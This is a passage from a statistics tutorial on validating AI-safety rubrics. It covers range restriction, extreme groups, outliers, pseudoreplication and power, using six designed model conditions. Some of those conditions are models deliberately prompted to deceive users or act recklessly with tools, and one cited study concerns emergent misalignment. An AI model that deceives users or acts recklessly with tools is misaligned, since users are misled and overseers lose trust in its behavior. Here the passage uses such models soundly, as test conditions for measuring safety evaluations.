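The correlation rises when u is above 1 (range enhancement) and falls when u is below 1 (range restriction). A weak correlation of 0.30 among ordinary models becomes 0.69 if a researcher triples the spread (u = 3). The team's correlation, 0.933 before rounding, drops to 0.54 when u is 0.25.

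Real data can follow the formula closely. *Direct Selection*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, uses the scores of people who took both the SAT and the ACT, two American college admissions tests. The two scores correlate at 0.66. Among people who scored above 1200 on the SAT, SAT scores vary about half as much (u = 0.51). The correlation in this group is 0.43, and the formula predicts 0.41.

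### How designed conditions break the formula

The formula relies on three assumptions, and designed conditions can violate all of them. The relation must be a straight line, the residual scatter must be equally large at every score, and the researchers must have chosen their cases by the score itself, as they do when they choose people by their SAT scores.

The rate of safe behavior can't rise above 100%, so the line has to flatten near the top. Behavior can also change in steps. In the study of graded prompts, the three middle settings had practically the same effect on GPT-4o. If the line is steep between misbehaving and ordinary models but nearly flat among ordinary ones, the formula will overstate how well the rubric ranks ordinary models.

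The scatter may also be unequal across conditions. A prompt that states an absolute rule can make a model behave much the same way in every scenario, while an ordinary model's behavior depends more on the details of each case. Random error in a percentage also shrinks near 0% and 100%. With 100 scenarios, the standard error is about 5 percentage points when the true rate is 50%, but only about 2 when it is 95%. If the scatter is smaller at the extremes than in the middle, the study will make deployed models look more predictable than they are.

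The assumption about selection causes the most trouble. The team produced its misbehaving models by changing a disposition, which changed both the rubric scores and the behavior, rather than by selecting models with low scores from a population. *Correction for Range Restriction* (Carretta and Ree, 2021), a guide for the US Air Force, lists the standard formula as inappropriate when selection was based on some other variable. The formulas for that case still assume selection from an existing population. Nobody deploys a model with a prompt that tells it to deceive its users, so no population of deployed models contains the team's most extreme conditions.

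The slope can also mislead. It stays the same when researchers select on the rubric score, but not when they select on the outcome. Suppose a team tries many prompts and keeps those that produce the most clearly safe or unsafe behavior. If the correlation among ordinary models is 0.30 and both variables are measured in standard deviations, the slope is also 0.30. If the selection triples the spread of behavior, the correlation rises to 0.69, as before, but the slope rises more than fivefold, to 1.57.

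A prompt can also set the slope directly. If researchers prompt a model to be slightly evasive in conversation and extremely reckless with tools, the slope between that condition and an ordinary model will be steep because of the prompt. Researchers should therefore say how they chose their conditions whenever they report a slope.

### The danger of guessing u

Even when its assumptions hold, the formula needs a value for u. Research on hiring shows what can happen when that value is a guess.

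Employers want to know whether a test predicts job performance, but they can only observe the performance of people they hired. Those people often vary less on the test than the applicants did, so the observed correlation is too low, and researchers use the formula to correct it upward. The correction requires the standard deviation of the applicants' test scores, which most studies don't report. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, examined five ways reviewers had dealt with the missing figure and concluded that all five had serious flaws and often led to substantial overcorrection.

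Range restriction can be measured by dividing the standard deviation of applicants' test scores by that of the people hired. A review of cognitive ability tests in Europe had this ratio for only 20 of its 120 studies, and the reviewers applied the average, 1.61, to all 120. Together with a correction for unreliable performance ratings, this raised the correlation between test scores and job performance from 0.29 to 0.62. But about 78% of the studies had tested current employees, who had usually been hired by some other method. Hiring by another method narrows the spread of test scores only slightly, so the appropriate correction for those studies is usually below 10%.

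Other reviewers inferred the ratio from hiring rates, assuming that employers had used only the test. Sackett and colleagues checked this approach on 174 colleges. The average college accepted 62% of applicants, which would imply a ratio of 1.54 if SAT scores alone had decided admission. The actual ratio was 1.2. An influential 1983 analysis of a US government aptitude test used a ratio of 1.5, obtained by pooling employees from many jobs. A later set of 264 comparable studies gave a ratio of 1.06.

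In one case the reviewers made up a selection rate of 5% for employers with no records, although the data they did have implied a rate of about 50%. After reconsidering the corrections, Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimated average validity of most selection methods by 0.10 to 0.20.

Carretta and Ree are more favorable to correction and argue that it usually brings an estimate closer to the truth. They cite an experiment that calculated the validity of aptitude scores under increasingly strict selection, in which the corrected figure was always closer to the true one. But the experimenters had data on the whole unselected group, so they didn't have to guess u. Carretta and Ree also list correcting without the necessary information as a common mistake. Their evidence supports correcting with a known u, while Sackett and colleagues' evidence is against correcting with a borrowed or invented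 one.

When no trustworthy ratio exists, Sackett and colleagues recommend leaving the correlation uncorrected, because the result will be a modest underestimate. A safety team can't adopt that rule. Its conditions vary more than the models of interest, so its uncorrected figure is an overestimate, and possibly a large one. This is how the team's 0.93 depends on u, assuming the formula applies:

| Spread of deployed models, relative to the conditions | Correlation |
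|---|---|
| The same | 0.93 |
| Half | 0.79 |
| A third | 0.65 |
| A quarter | 0.54 |
| An eighth | 0.31 |

A safety team is better placed than an employer because it can estimate u without measuring any behavior. It only has to score ordinary conversations from a range of deployed models and calculate the standard deviation of the scores. The estimate will still be imprecise if the sample is small. If the scores of ten deployed models had a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true value would run from about 3.4 to 9.1 points, and the corrected correlation could be anywhere from 0.41 to 0.76. That range doesn't include the uncertainty in the 0.93 itself, which has a wide confidence interval because it is based on only six conditions.

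### Two clusters with no correlation inside them

A high correlation can also appear when the rubric cannot rank similar models. Suppose a study has many unsafe models and equally many safe ones, and rubric scores and behavior are unrelated within each cluster. The cluster means are d within-cluster standard deviations apart on both variables.

Each center is then d/2 from the overall average. The gap between the clusters adds d²/4 to the variance of each variable, on top of the variance of 1 inside the clusters. It also adds d²/4 to their covariance, the average product of the two distances from the mean, which is otherwise zero. Dividing the covariance by the total variance gives

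r = (d²/4) / (1 + d²/4)

| Distance between clusters (d) | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.90 |

A researcher can therefore get a correlation of 0.90 by building two sufficiently different kinds of model. The rubric only has to tell the two kinds apart, as in a known-groups test. It could even rank models backward within each cluster. If the correlation inside both clusters were −0.50 and the clusters were 6 standard deviations apart, the overall correlation would still be 0.85.

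Correcting for range does not solve this problem. At d = 6, the standard deviation across the whole study is about 3.2 times the one inside a cluster. Putting r = 0.90 and u = 1/3.2 into the formula gives a correlation of about 0.55 for models within a cluster, when the true correlation is zero. The formula fails because it assumes that the slope between the clusters also holds within each cluster, where the slope is actually zero.

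The same reasoning applies to the running example, which has three groups rather than two. If many models formed three equal, evenly spaced groups, with neighboring groups 4.5 within-group standard deviations apart on both variables, the correlation would be 0.93 even if the variables were unrelated within every group. The team has only two models in each group, far too few to rule out that the variables are unrelated within groups.

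### What extreme groups are good for

Psychologists have debated a similar design for decades. In the extreme groups approach, a researcher selects only people with very high or very low scores on one measure, then compares the two groups on another. *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach* (Preacher, Rucker and colleagues, 2005) mentions an early case from 1900, in which Alfred Binet, a pioneer of intelligence testing, gave a battery of mental tests to the 5 children considered most intelligent and the 6 considered least intelligent in a class of 32.

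The design has an advantage in statistical power, the probability of detecting a relation that exists. When measuring the outcome is expensive, a researcher learns more from 100 people at the extremes than from 100 people across the whole range. In 1961 the statistician Leonard Feldt worked out what fraction of people to keep at each end. A smaller fraction increases the contrast between the groups but leaves fewer people to compare. The best balance for comparing the two groups' averages is about 25% to 27% at each end, which became known as the 27 percent rule.

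With normally distributed scores, keeping only the top and bottom 27% multiplies the standard deviation by 1.32. A correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.38, and 100 people chosen this way give about as much power as 175 chosen at random. If the researcher has already measured everyone, discarding the middle lowers power instead.

Designed conditions can give a much larger gain, since researchers can create extremes that are hard to find. If the regression line and the scatter around it are the same for all models, the team's six conditions estimate the slope about as precisely as 81 deployed models with a standard deviation of 5 points would. For a team that doesn't yet know whether its rubric has any relation to behavior, a few widely spaced conditions are a sensible and efficient start. In *Extreme Groups Designs*, Preacher (2015) likewise considers pilot studies the best use of the approach.

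The drawback of using extreme groups is that the correlation no longer describes the population. Feldt thought researchers should use them only to decide whether a linear relation exists, and never to measure its strength. Preacher and colleagues agree, and advise against combining such correlations with those from other studies. They recommend reporting the slope, which remains unbiased when cases are selected by score if the relation is linear. But a study of extremes can't show whether the relation is linear, because it leaves out the intermediate cases that could reveal a curve.

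Preacher and colleagues extend the warning to experiments. If a researcher compares people working under no distraction with people working under heavy distraction, the standardized effect size applies to those two levels and may not apply to any others. They discuss this only briefly and call for more research, but every team that builds one very unsafe model and one very safe one faces the same problem.

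Extreme scores are also partly due to luck. Preacher and colleagues simulated 1,000 people who took a test twice, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two results. Of those in the top or bottom quarter the first time, only about 76% were in the same quarter the second time. A safety team that drafts twenty prompts and keeps those with the most extreme pilot scores should therefore collect new transcripts for the study, because reusing the pilot transcripts would make the conditions seem further apart than they are.

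### Outliers in the evaluation of translation metrics

The closest precedent for the safety team's problem comes from machine translation. Developers rely on automatic metrics, programs that score translations in place of human raters. To find out which metrics to trust, the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) had people rate the output of many systems. It then correlated each metric's average scores with the average human ratings across systems. Each system was one data point, like each condition in the running example.

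Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, reexamined the 2019 results, which included 22 English-to-German translation systems, two of them far worse than the rest. Mathur and colleagues repeatedly drew ten of these systems at random. Whenever a sample included the worst system, every metric they studied had a correlation above 0.97 with the human ratings. A researcher who saw only such a sample would have thought all the metrics excellent and had little reason to prefer one to another.

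Removing the two outliers revealed large differences:

| Metric (English to German) | All 22 systems | Without the 2 outliers |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

YiSi-2, which compares a translation with the original text instead of with a human translation, is a real example of the two-cluster case. Its scores separated the very bad systems from the other 20, but had no relation to the human ratings of those 20.

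An outlier can also lower a correlation. For translation from Gujarati to English, most metrics gave one poor system too high a score, and removing it raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97. The higher figure alone would be misleading because it leaves out a serious error in BLEU's scores. Mathur and colleagues therefore used only the human ratings to identify outliers, so that they would not discard systems just because a metric had scored them wrongly.

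Their outlier rule takes each system's distance from the median human rating and divides it by 1.483 times the median of all those distances. It removes systems with a result above 2.5. Unlike the mean and standard deviation, medians hardly change when a few values are extreme. The rule works when most systems are similar and one or two are not, which isn't the case with designed conditions. In the running example, it removes nothing. The worst model gets a value of only about 2.0, because four of the six conditions are deliberately extreme, which makes the median distance large. A team with designed conditions has to leave out whole groups of them instead.

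Correlations among a few similar systems are also erratic. For German to English, BLEU correlated perfectly with the human ratings on the systems ranked second to fifth, but had a correlation of −1 on the top four. Mathur and colleagues concluded that WMT had too few systems for this method to show whether metrics become less reliable as systems improve.

### Scoring only realistic pairs

After removing outliers, researchers still have to decide which of the remaining systems make a fair test. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) proposed basing that choice on how people use the metric. In text summarization, researchers mostly compare a new system with a slightly older one. Papers that tested on a standard set of news articles reported an average improvement of 0.5 points on ROUGE, a metric that counts the words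 a summary shares with one written by a person. But the systems used to test ROUGE often differed by 5 points or more.

Deutsch and colleagues therefore tested metrics only on pairs of systems with similar metric scores. They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that the metric and the human raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, with an adjustment for ties. On two datasets, ROUGE had a τ of 0.45 and 0.73 over all pairs. For pairs within 0.5 points of each other, τ fell to 0.08 and 0.0. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.08 means that the metric and the raters agree on 54% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. For BERTScore, a newer metric, τ on one dataset fell from 0.77 over all pairs to 0.42 over the fifth of pairs with the closest scores.

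These low figures are uncertain because the two datasets had only 16 and 25 systems, so few pairs were close, and the human ratings may not have been precise enough to order those pairs correctly. Deutsch and colleagues present the results as their best estimates and call for more human judgments. Their method is still the right one for a rubric meant to compare similar models, since it measures accuracy on the decisions people will make.

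Similar declines have appeared elsewhere. Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi (2024), in *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction*, found that existing metrics couldn't reliably distinguish the best systems for correcting grammar. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DoGMaTiQ*, describe a case in which automatic and manual assessments of 75 search systems agreed with a τ of 0.89, but τ was 0.51 for the top 20. When they tested their own method of evaluating written reports on a subset of the most important systems, its correlations stayed nearly the same. A drop is therefore common but not inevitable, and a team that repeats its analysis on similar models may find that its rubric still works.

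### Reliability also depends on spread

Setting the conditions far apart also raises the rubric's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the things scored. If those differences grow while the errors stay the same size, reliability goes up even though the judge is no better.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged short science answers against ten-item checklists and got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. Zhu then simulated a judge with that error rate and varied only how much the answers differed in the share of checklist items they satisfied. Zhu measured reliability with KR-20, which reflects how consistently a checklist's yes-or-no items rank the answers. KR-20 was 0.01 when all the answers had the same underlying rate of satisfying items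 and 0.68 at the widest spread.

A wider spread can also make a less accurate judge look as reliable as a better one. In the same simulation, a judge with a 10% error rate had a KR-20 of 0.451 on one set of answers, and a judge with a 20% error rate had 0.457 on a more varied set. Zhu recommends reporting the spread of the scored material next to any reliability figure. Where correct verdicts are available, researchers should also calculate the figure for a judge that makes no errors. On the real answers, KR-20 was 0.52 for both Claude and the error-free verdicts, so the figure gave no information about Claude's accuracy.

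A rubric that is reliable across designed conditions can be much less reliable across deployed models, which may differ less from one another. *Direct Selection* gives the reliability at a new spread as 1 − (1 − r)/u², where r is the original reliability and u is the new spread divided by the original one. Suppose the rubric has a reliability of 0.95 across the team's six conditions. Among deployed models with a quarter of the spread, its reliability would be 0.20. Most of the variation between those models' scores would then be error, and their ranking could change considerably if the team scored them again.

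A team that measures agreement between judges only on its misbehaving and careful models will probably also overestimate how well judges agree on ordinary ones, since Bloom's best judge agreed with people most consistently at the two ends of the scale.

### A parallel in medical testing

Medical researchers call a version of this problem spectrum bias. The quickest way to evaluate a diagnostic test is to try it on people who certainly have the disease and on healthy volunteers. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe these groups as "the sickest of the sick" and the "healthiest of the healthy". Doctors need the test for patients in between, who may have mild disease or another condition that resembles it.

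Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, compared the designs of 184 studies covering 218 tests. According to Pavlou and colleagues, studies that recruited patients and controls separately overestimated performance threefold compared with studies that recruited one group and then tested everyone in it. *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2006) examined meta-analyses of at least ten studies each and found that studies that didn't enroll eligible patients consecutively, and so could leave out difficult cases, overestimated accuracy by about 50%.

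Pavlou and colleagues note that developers of medical AI still use separate groups for early validation, because such studies are convenient and make it easier to establish who has the disease. Such studies and designed conditions are both reasonable first steps for the same reason. In both cases, it is a mistake to quote the resulting accuracy as if it applied to the people or models the test will be used on.

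### Spacing the conditions and reporting the results

A team can keep the statistical power of extreme conditions while placing most of its conditions where the rubric will be used. In the running example, the two ordinary models average 65 points. If deployed models also average 65, with a standard deviation of 5, about 95% of them score between 55 and 75. Only two of the team's six conditions are in that range. With ten conditions, the team could put two at each extreme and six in that range, using mild prompts or several ordinary models for the six. It could then use the extreme conditions to test whether any relation exists, and the other six to test whether it holds among models similar to deployed ones.

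The team should report the slope, the residual scatter and the standard deviations of both variables in their original units. It would write that each additional rubric point is associated with 1.02 percentage points more safe behavior (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 1.57), and that a typical condition lies about 9 percentage points from the fitted line. It would add that rubric scores had a standard deviation of 20 points in the study and an estimated 5 among deployed models.

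These figures are more useful to a developer than the correlation. Suppose two models differ by 6 rubric points, as the team's two ordinary models do. The line predicts a difference of about 6 percentage points in safe behavior, but each model could easily be 9 points off the line. If the scatter is normally distributed and the line holds for ordinary models, the higher-scoring model will be safer about 69% of the time. With a difference of 30 rubric points, it will be safer more than 99% of the time. The rubric is therefore very good for identifying a model built to misbehave but mediocre for choosing between two release candidates.

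The team should also repeat the analysis without each extreme group:

| Conditions included | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.93 | 1.02 |
| Without the careful models | 0.91 | 1.15 |
| Without the misbehaving models | 0.50 | 0.53 |

The correlation depends mostly on the two misbehaving models. Removing them shrinks the spread of rubric scores by more than half, which, according to the formula, would by itself reduce the correlation to 0.75. The further drop to 0.50 could mean that the line is flatter among better-behaved models, or it could be chance. The team can't tell which, because with four conditions the confidence interval for the slope runs from about −2.2 to 3.3. The team needs more conditions in the middle before it can draw any conclusions about ordinary models.

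This kind of check can be inconclusive even when its result is reassuring. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, a review of a genetic test, repeated its analysis without four studies that had recruited obviously unaffected controls. The test still detected 80% of cases, and the reviewers concluded that those studies had made no material difference. But only five studies remained, and the confidence interval ran from 59% to 92%. A safety team should likewise report the interval for each reduced analysis, because a correlation across only a few conditions may stay high by chance.

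Finally, the team can count how often the rubric orders realistic pairs correctly. The team should decide what counts as realistic before seeing the results, using the spread of deployed models. If their standard deviation is 5 points, about 84% of pairs differ by 10 points or less, so 10 points is a reasonable limit. The six conditions form 15 pairs, and the rubric orders 13 of them correctly. Only four pairs differ by 10 points or less, and the rubric orders three of those correctly and misorders the fourth, which is the only pair of ordinary models.

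## Deciding how many conditions to run

The team in the running example collected 600 transcripts, 100 from each of six conditions. It wants to claim that models with higher rubric scores behave more safely, and the sample size for that claim is six, because each condition contributes one point to the correlation. Another hundred transcripts from a misbehaving model would describe that model more precisely but would not show whether a seventh model fits the pattern.

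*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) distinguishes the unit of observation, which is a single response, from the experimental unit, which is the smallest thing that researchers sample or manipulate independently. The right count is the number of experimental units. In a comparison of several models, the experimental unit is the model, so 20 runs of one model still count as one case.

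### Therapists, beetles and test questions

Suppose two therapists use a new treatment for depression and two others use the standard one, with 50 patients each. If one of the first two happens to be exceptional, the new treatment will look effective, and the difference may well be significant in a test that treats the 200 patients as independent. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) use therapists as an example in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* and explain that ignoring differences between them seriously inflates the rate of false positives. Ignoring differences between the words in a memory experiment has the same effect, a problem the psychologist Herbert Clark raised in 1973. In an earlier paper, *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), Judd, Westfall and Kenny proposed analyzing such data with models that treat both the people and the stimuli as samples.

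Statisticians call a factor random if its members stand for a larger set that the researcher wants to draw conclusions about, and fixed if the conclusions apply only to the members studied. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on scoring text with language models, notes that models can be either. The team has to treat its conditions as random because it wants to predict the behavior of models it has not tested. Even this treatment favors the team, since it assumes that the conditions were sampled from a population of models, and they were not.

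Ecologists call this mistake pseudoreplication, a term from Hurlbert's 1984 paper *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*. Hurlbert imagined a herbicide that has no effect on beetles and a field with 52 beetles per square meter in one half and 50 in the other. A researcher sprays one half, counts beetles at several spots in both, and runs a significance test. The chance of a false positive is 6% with 3 samples from each half, 16% with 30, and 88% with 300, because larger samples more reliably detect the small difference that existed before spraying. If the researcher instead sprays many small plots chosen at random, the chance stays at 5% however many plots there are.

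Two versions of a model also differ in many small ways, so with enough transcripts their scores will differ significantly even if the intended disposition isn't the reason. Treating transcripts from one model as independent replicates of a condition is called pseudoreplication. Hurlbert reviewed ecological field experiments and found this error in 48% of those that used significance tests.

Evaluations of language models have the same problem at the level of test questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Questions about the same passage are not independent, and accounting for this tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. The 9,622 questions therefore gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

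Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models five attempts at each of 99 programming problems. About 80% of the time, a model either passed a problem on all five attempts or failed it on all five. Treating each model's 495 attempts as independent made the confidence intervals about half as wide as they should be for predicting results on new problems, but about twice as wide as necessary for results on those 99 problems. The correct width therefore depends heavily on whether the problems are treated as random or fixed. With intervals suited to new problems, Zhou and colleagues could not distinguish the models in 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs on their leaderboard.

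Some safety researchers choose the unit of analysis in advance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the responses to them as one unit. According to its statistical appendix, using the wrong unit can narrow an estimate's interval without changing the estimate, which makes the error hard to spot. Even so, the paper treats 195 rows from 75 prompts as separate observations in one set of probes. Grouping by prompt is right for claims about how a given model responds to new prompts, but claims about new models require grouping by model.

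### The design effect

How much a group of transcripts adds depends on how similar they are. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation among transcripts that comes from differences between conditions. If the team's rubric scores have an ICC of 0.3, scores within a condition have a standard deviation of about 30 points. With m transcripts in each condition, the variance of the overall average is larger than it would be for independent transcripts by a factor called the design effect:

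design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

With m = 100 and an ICC of 0.3, the design effect is 30.7, so the team's 600 transcripts provide about as much information about the average score of such models as 600 / 30.7 ≈ 20 independent transcripts would. Collecting 1,000 transcripts from each condition would barely change this figure, because with six conditions it can never exceed 6 / 0.3 = 20. Spreading the original 600 transcripts over 24 conditions would raise it to 73.

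The effective sample size of 20 applies only to estimating an average. For the relation between rubric scores and behavior, each of the six conditions contributes one pair of averages. Fitting a line to these six points uses two degrees of freedom, one for its height and one for its slope, which leaves four for estimating how far the points stray from it, no matter how many transcripts each condition has.

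Across the four better-behaved conditions, the correlation is 0.50, which is far from significant (p = 0.50). Suppose the team instead pairs each transcript's rubric score with the rate of safe behavior in its condition and treats the 400 pairs as independent. The correlation drops to 0.12 because individual transcripts vary a lot, but p falls to 0.013. The team would then report a significant relation among ordinary and careful models, even though it had tested only four of them.

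The simplest remedy is to average the transcripts in each condition and analyze the averages, as Hurlbert recommends. When every condition has the same number of transcripts, this gives the same answer as a multilevel model, which represents transcripts and conditions separately. Researchers can also keep all the transcripts and correct the standard errors for clustering, but the usual corrections need many clusters. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, warn that with 11 to 20 models, tests with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% have an actual rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that standard intervals, including clustered ones, fail on small evaluations, and that a Bayesian model of the clusters does better.

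### How strong a correlation has to be

The fewer conditions a study has, the stronger a correlation must be to reach significance. The table gives the smallest correlation, positive or negative, that reaches p < 0.05 when scores follow a normal distribution.

| Number of conditions | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.950 |
| 5 | 0.878 |
| 6 | 0.811 |
| 8 | 0.707 |
| 10 | 0.632 |
| 20 | 0.444 |

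With four conditions and no real relation, every correlation from −1 to 1 is equally likely, so a correlation must be above 0.95 or below −0.95 to be significant at the 5% level. The team's correlation of 0.93 passes the threshold for six conditions. That threshold is for a single test, so a team that tests 12 criteria needs a stricter one.

Significance says little about how strong the relation is, so the team also needs a confidence interval. The sampling distribution of a high correlation is lopsided, because r can't exceed 1. The statistician R. A. Fisher found a transformation that makes it nearly normal:

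z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of conditions. For r = 0.93, z is 1.66. With six conditions the standard error is 0.58, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from 0.53 to 2.79. Converting these ends back to correlations gives an interval of 0.48 to 0.99. (Starting from the unrounded 0.933 raises the lower end to 0.50.)

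This interval applies to models that vary as much as the team's conditions. If deployed models have a quarter of that spread, the interval becomes 0.14 to 0.90 after the range correction. Even if all the correction's assumptions hold, the rubric might be anywhere from nearly useless to excellent for ranking deployed models.

### Exact tests and their limits

A permutation test does not require normality. The researcher keeps the rubric scores in place, reassigns the behavior rates to the conditions in every possible order, and counts how often the correlation is at least as strong as the observed one. Six rates have 720 possible orders. In the running example, 6 of these, including the observed order, give a correlation of 0.93 or stronger, so p = 6/720 = 0.008, close to the 0.007 from the standard test.

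In a test of ranks, the number of possible orders of the conditions limits how small the p-value can be. Four conditions have 24 orders. If the rubric ranks all four perfectly, only that order and its exact reverse are as extreme, so the two-sided p-value is 2/24 = 0.083. A study with four conditions therefore can't reach two-sided significance at the 0.05 level, no matter how good the rubric is. With five conditions, a perfect ranking gives 2/120 = 0.017.

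The p-value has a similar minimum when comparing two groups. There are 20 ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so even if all three misbehaving models score below all three careful ones, the two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. With four models in each group, the minimum is 2/70, or about 0.03. A t-test can produce a smaller p-value from the same six models, but only by assuming a shape for the distribution, which can't be confirmed with three models per group.

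### How many conditions are enough

A study also needs enough statistical power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. By Fisher's transformation, the number of conditions this requires is

n = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) / z)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold, 0.84 comes from the 80% power, and z is the transformed true correlation. A true correlation of 0.5 has a z of 0.549, so the team would need about 29 conditions. It would need about 14 for a correlation of 0.7 and about 85 for 0.3.

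With six conditions and a true correlation of 0.5, the chance of a significant result is about one in six. A significant result would also overstate the correlation, because the observed value must reach 0.811 to be significant. A reader who sees only the significant studies would conclude that rubrics predict behavior much better than they do.

Standard software for planning evaluations can make a study seem large enough when it has too few conditions. *evalci* (2026), for example, calculates how many test items a researcher needs to detect a given gap between two models. That figure is useful for comparing the two models, but it can't replace a calculation based on the number of conditions. The psychology workflow recommends planning around independent units, and cites research in which the low variability of language-model responses made a standard power calculation far too optimistic.

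Validation studies often include few systems. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied six widely used datasets for testing automatic metrics of text quality, which had between 60 and 376 inputs but only 5 to 16 systems. They found that pooling every output into one correlation distinguished metrics best, and that averaging each system's scores before correlating them distinguished metrics worst.

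This is not a reason to pool the team's transcripts. The paper's test swaps the scores that two metrics gave to individual outputs and holds the set of systems fixed, so it tests which metric matches human ratings better on those systems. The team wants to know whether its rubric will work on other models, and pooling adds no information about that.

### Conditions that share an origin

Six conditions may provide less evidence than six independent models. Two misbehaving models made from the same base model, with prompts by the same author, are likely to share side effects. If the judge penalizes that author's style, both rubric scores will be too low. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed are also closely related. They show how much the results of one training recipe vary, but not how another recipe would turn out.

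Hurlbert described a physical version of this problem. Suppose a researcher compares two treatments in eight fish tanks, and the four tanks in each treatment share a pump. If one pump fails, it affects every tank in that treatment, so the four tanks aren't four independent tests. Hurlbert's solution was to give every tank its own pump or connect all eight to a single pump.

Both solutions work for model conditions. A team can use a different base model and prompt author for each condition, although this gets expensive. Or it can make an unsafe, an ordinary and a careful version of every base model. Any peculiarity of a base model then affects all three versions, so comparing them removes much of its effect. The worst arrangement is to make all the unsafe conditions from one base model and all the careful ones from another.

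The design effect shows roughly how much precision a study loses when its conditions are not independent. Suppose a study has 20 conditions in four families of five, and the errors of conditions in the same family correlate at 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so for estimating an average, the 20 conditions give about as much precision as 7 independent ones.

In the running example, the cautious choice is to treat the six models as three families of two (misbehaving, ordinary and careful). Averaging within families raises the correlation from 0.93 to 0.99, but p also rises, from 0.007 to 0.086, because only three points remain. Three families can be ranked in only six ways, so a permutation test of their ranking can't produce a two-sided p-value below 0.33.

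### Leaving out one condition or one family

A strong correlation may depend heavily on a single condition. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, repeat a warning from translation research that outlying systems can inflate a correlation by any amount. To check, the team can recalculate the correlation six times, leaving out a different condition each time.

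| Condition left out | Correlation among the other five |
|---|---|
| Misbehaving model 1 | 0.87 |
| Misbehaving model 2 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary model 1 | 0.97 |
| Ordinary model 2 | 0.94 |
| Careful model 1 | 0.94 |
| Careful model 2 | 0.91 |

The correlation stays high, so no single condition is responsible for it. But without the first misbehaving model, p is 0.052, so the significance of the result depends on that one model.

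Leaving out one condition is a weak test when another member of its family stays in, because the remaining member can keep the fitted line in almost the same place. Leaving out a whole family is a more demanding test. As noted earlier, the correlation drops to 0.50 without the misbehaving models, while it is 0.98 without the ordinary models.

The team can also use the remaining conditions to predict the family it left out. A line through the ordinary and careful models predicts that the two misbehaving models will behave safely 58% and 62% of the time, but the actual rates are 31% and 50%. The line gets the direction right but badly underestimates how unsafe the first misbehaving model is.

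Families can be defined by base model, prompt author or training recipe. If the study includes several base models, the team should leave out each one in turn, then do the same for prompt authors and training recipes. A correlation that drops sharply when one author's prompts are left out probably reflects something about those prompts. Because these checks reuse the same data, their results are not independent confirmations. The checks also can't reveal a flaw that affects every condition, such as a judge that makes the same mistake throughout.

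### When more transcripts help

More transcripts make each condition's average more precise. In the running example, rubric scores within a condition have a standard deviation of about 30 points, so the average of 100 transcripts has a standard error of 3 points. This is small compared with the 20-point spread across the six conditions.

Sampling error matters more when the models are similar. If the true average scores of deployed models have a standard deviation of 5 points, sampling error would account for about 26% of the variance in observed averages with 100 transcripts per model, but only 4% with 900. Extra transcripts are therefore worth collecting when the conditions have similar average scores or the behavior is rare.

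Collecting more transcripts and scenarios reduces sampling error, but not the real differences between conditions that put points off the line. In the example, a typical condition lies about 8.8 percentage points from the line, which is a variance of 77. If each rate of safe behavior comes from 100 scenarios, sampling error in the scores and the rates accounts for about 28 of that. The other 49 comes from the real differences between conditions.

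The table uses these figures to compare designs by how far the 95% confidence interval would extend on either side of the example's slope of 1.02. The table assumes that additional conditions have the same spread and scatter as the original six, and that each condition has as many scenarios as transcripts.

| Conditions | Transcripts per condition | Total transcripts | Margin on the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
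| 6 | 100 | 600 | ±0.55 |
| 6 | Unlimited | Unlimited | ±0.44 |
| 12 | 50 | 600 | ±0.36 |
| 12 | 100 | 1,200 | ±0.31 |
| 24 | 25 | 600 | ±0.29 |

Spreading the same 600 transcripts over 12 conditions is better than collecting unlimited transcripts from six. Using 24 conditions helps a little more, but each condition's average is then based on only 25 transcripts, and the noise in those averages flattens the estimated slope by about 8%.

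The best balance depends on what a new condition costs. Zhou and colleagues derived the best number of attempts per problem when problems cost more than attempts, and the same formula works for transcripts per condition:

m* = √( (σₜ² / σ꜀²) × (cost of a condition / cost of a transcript) )

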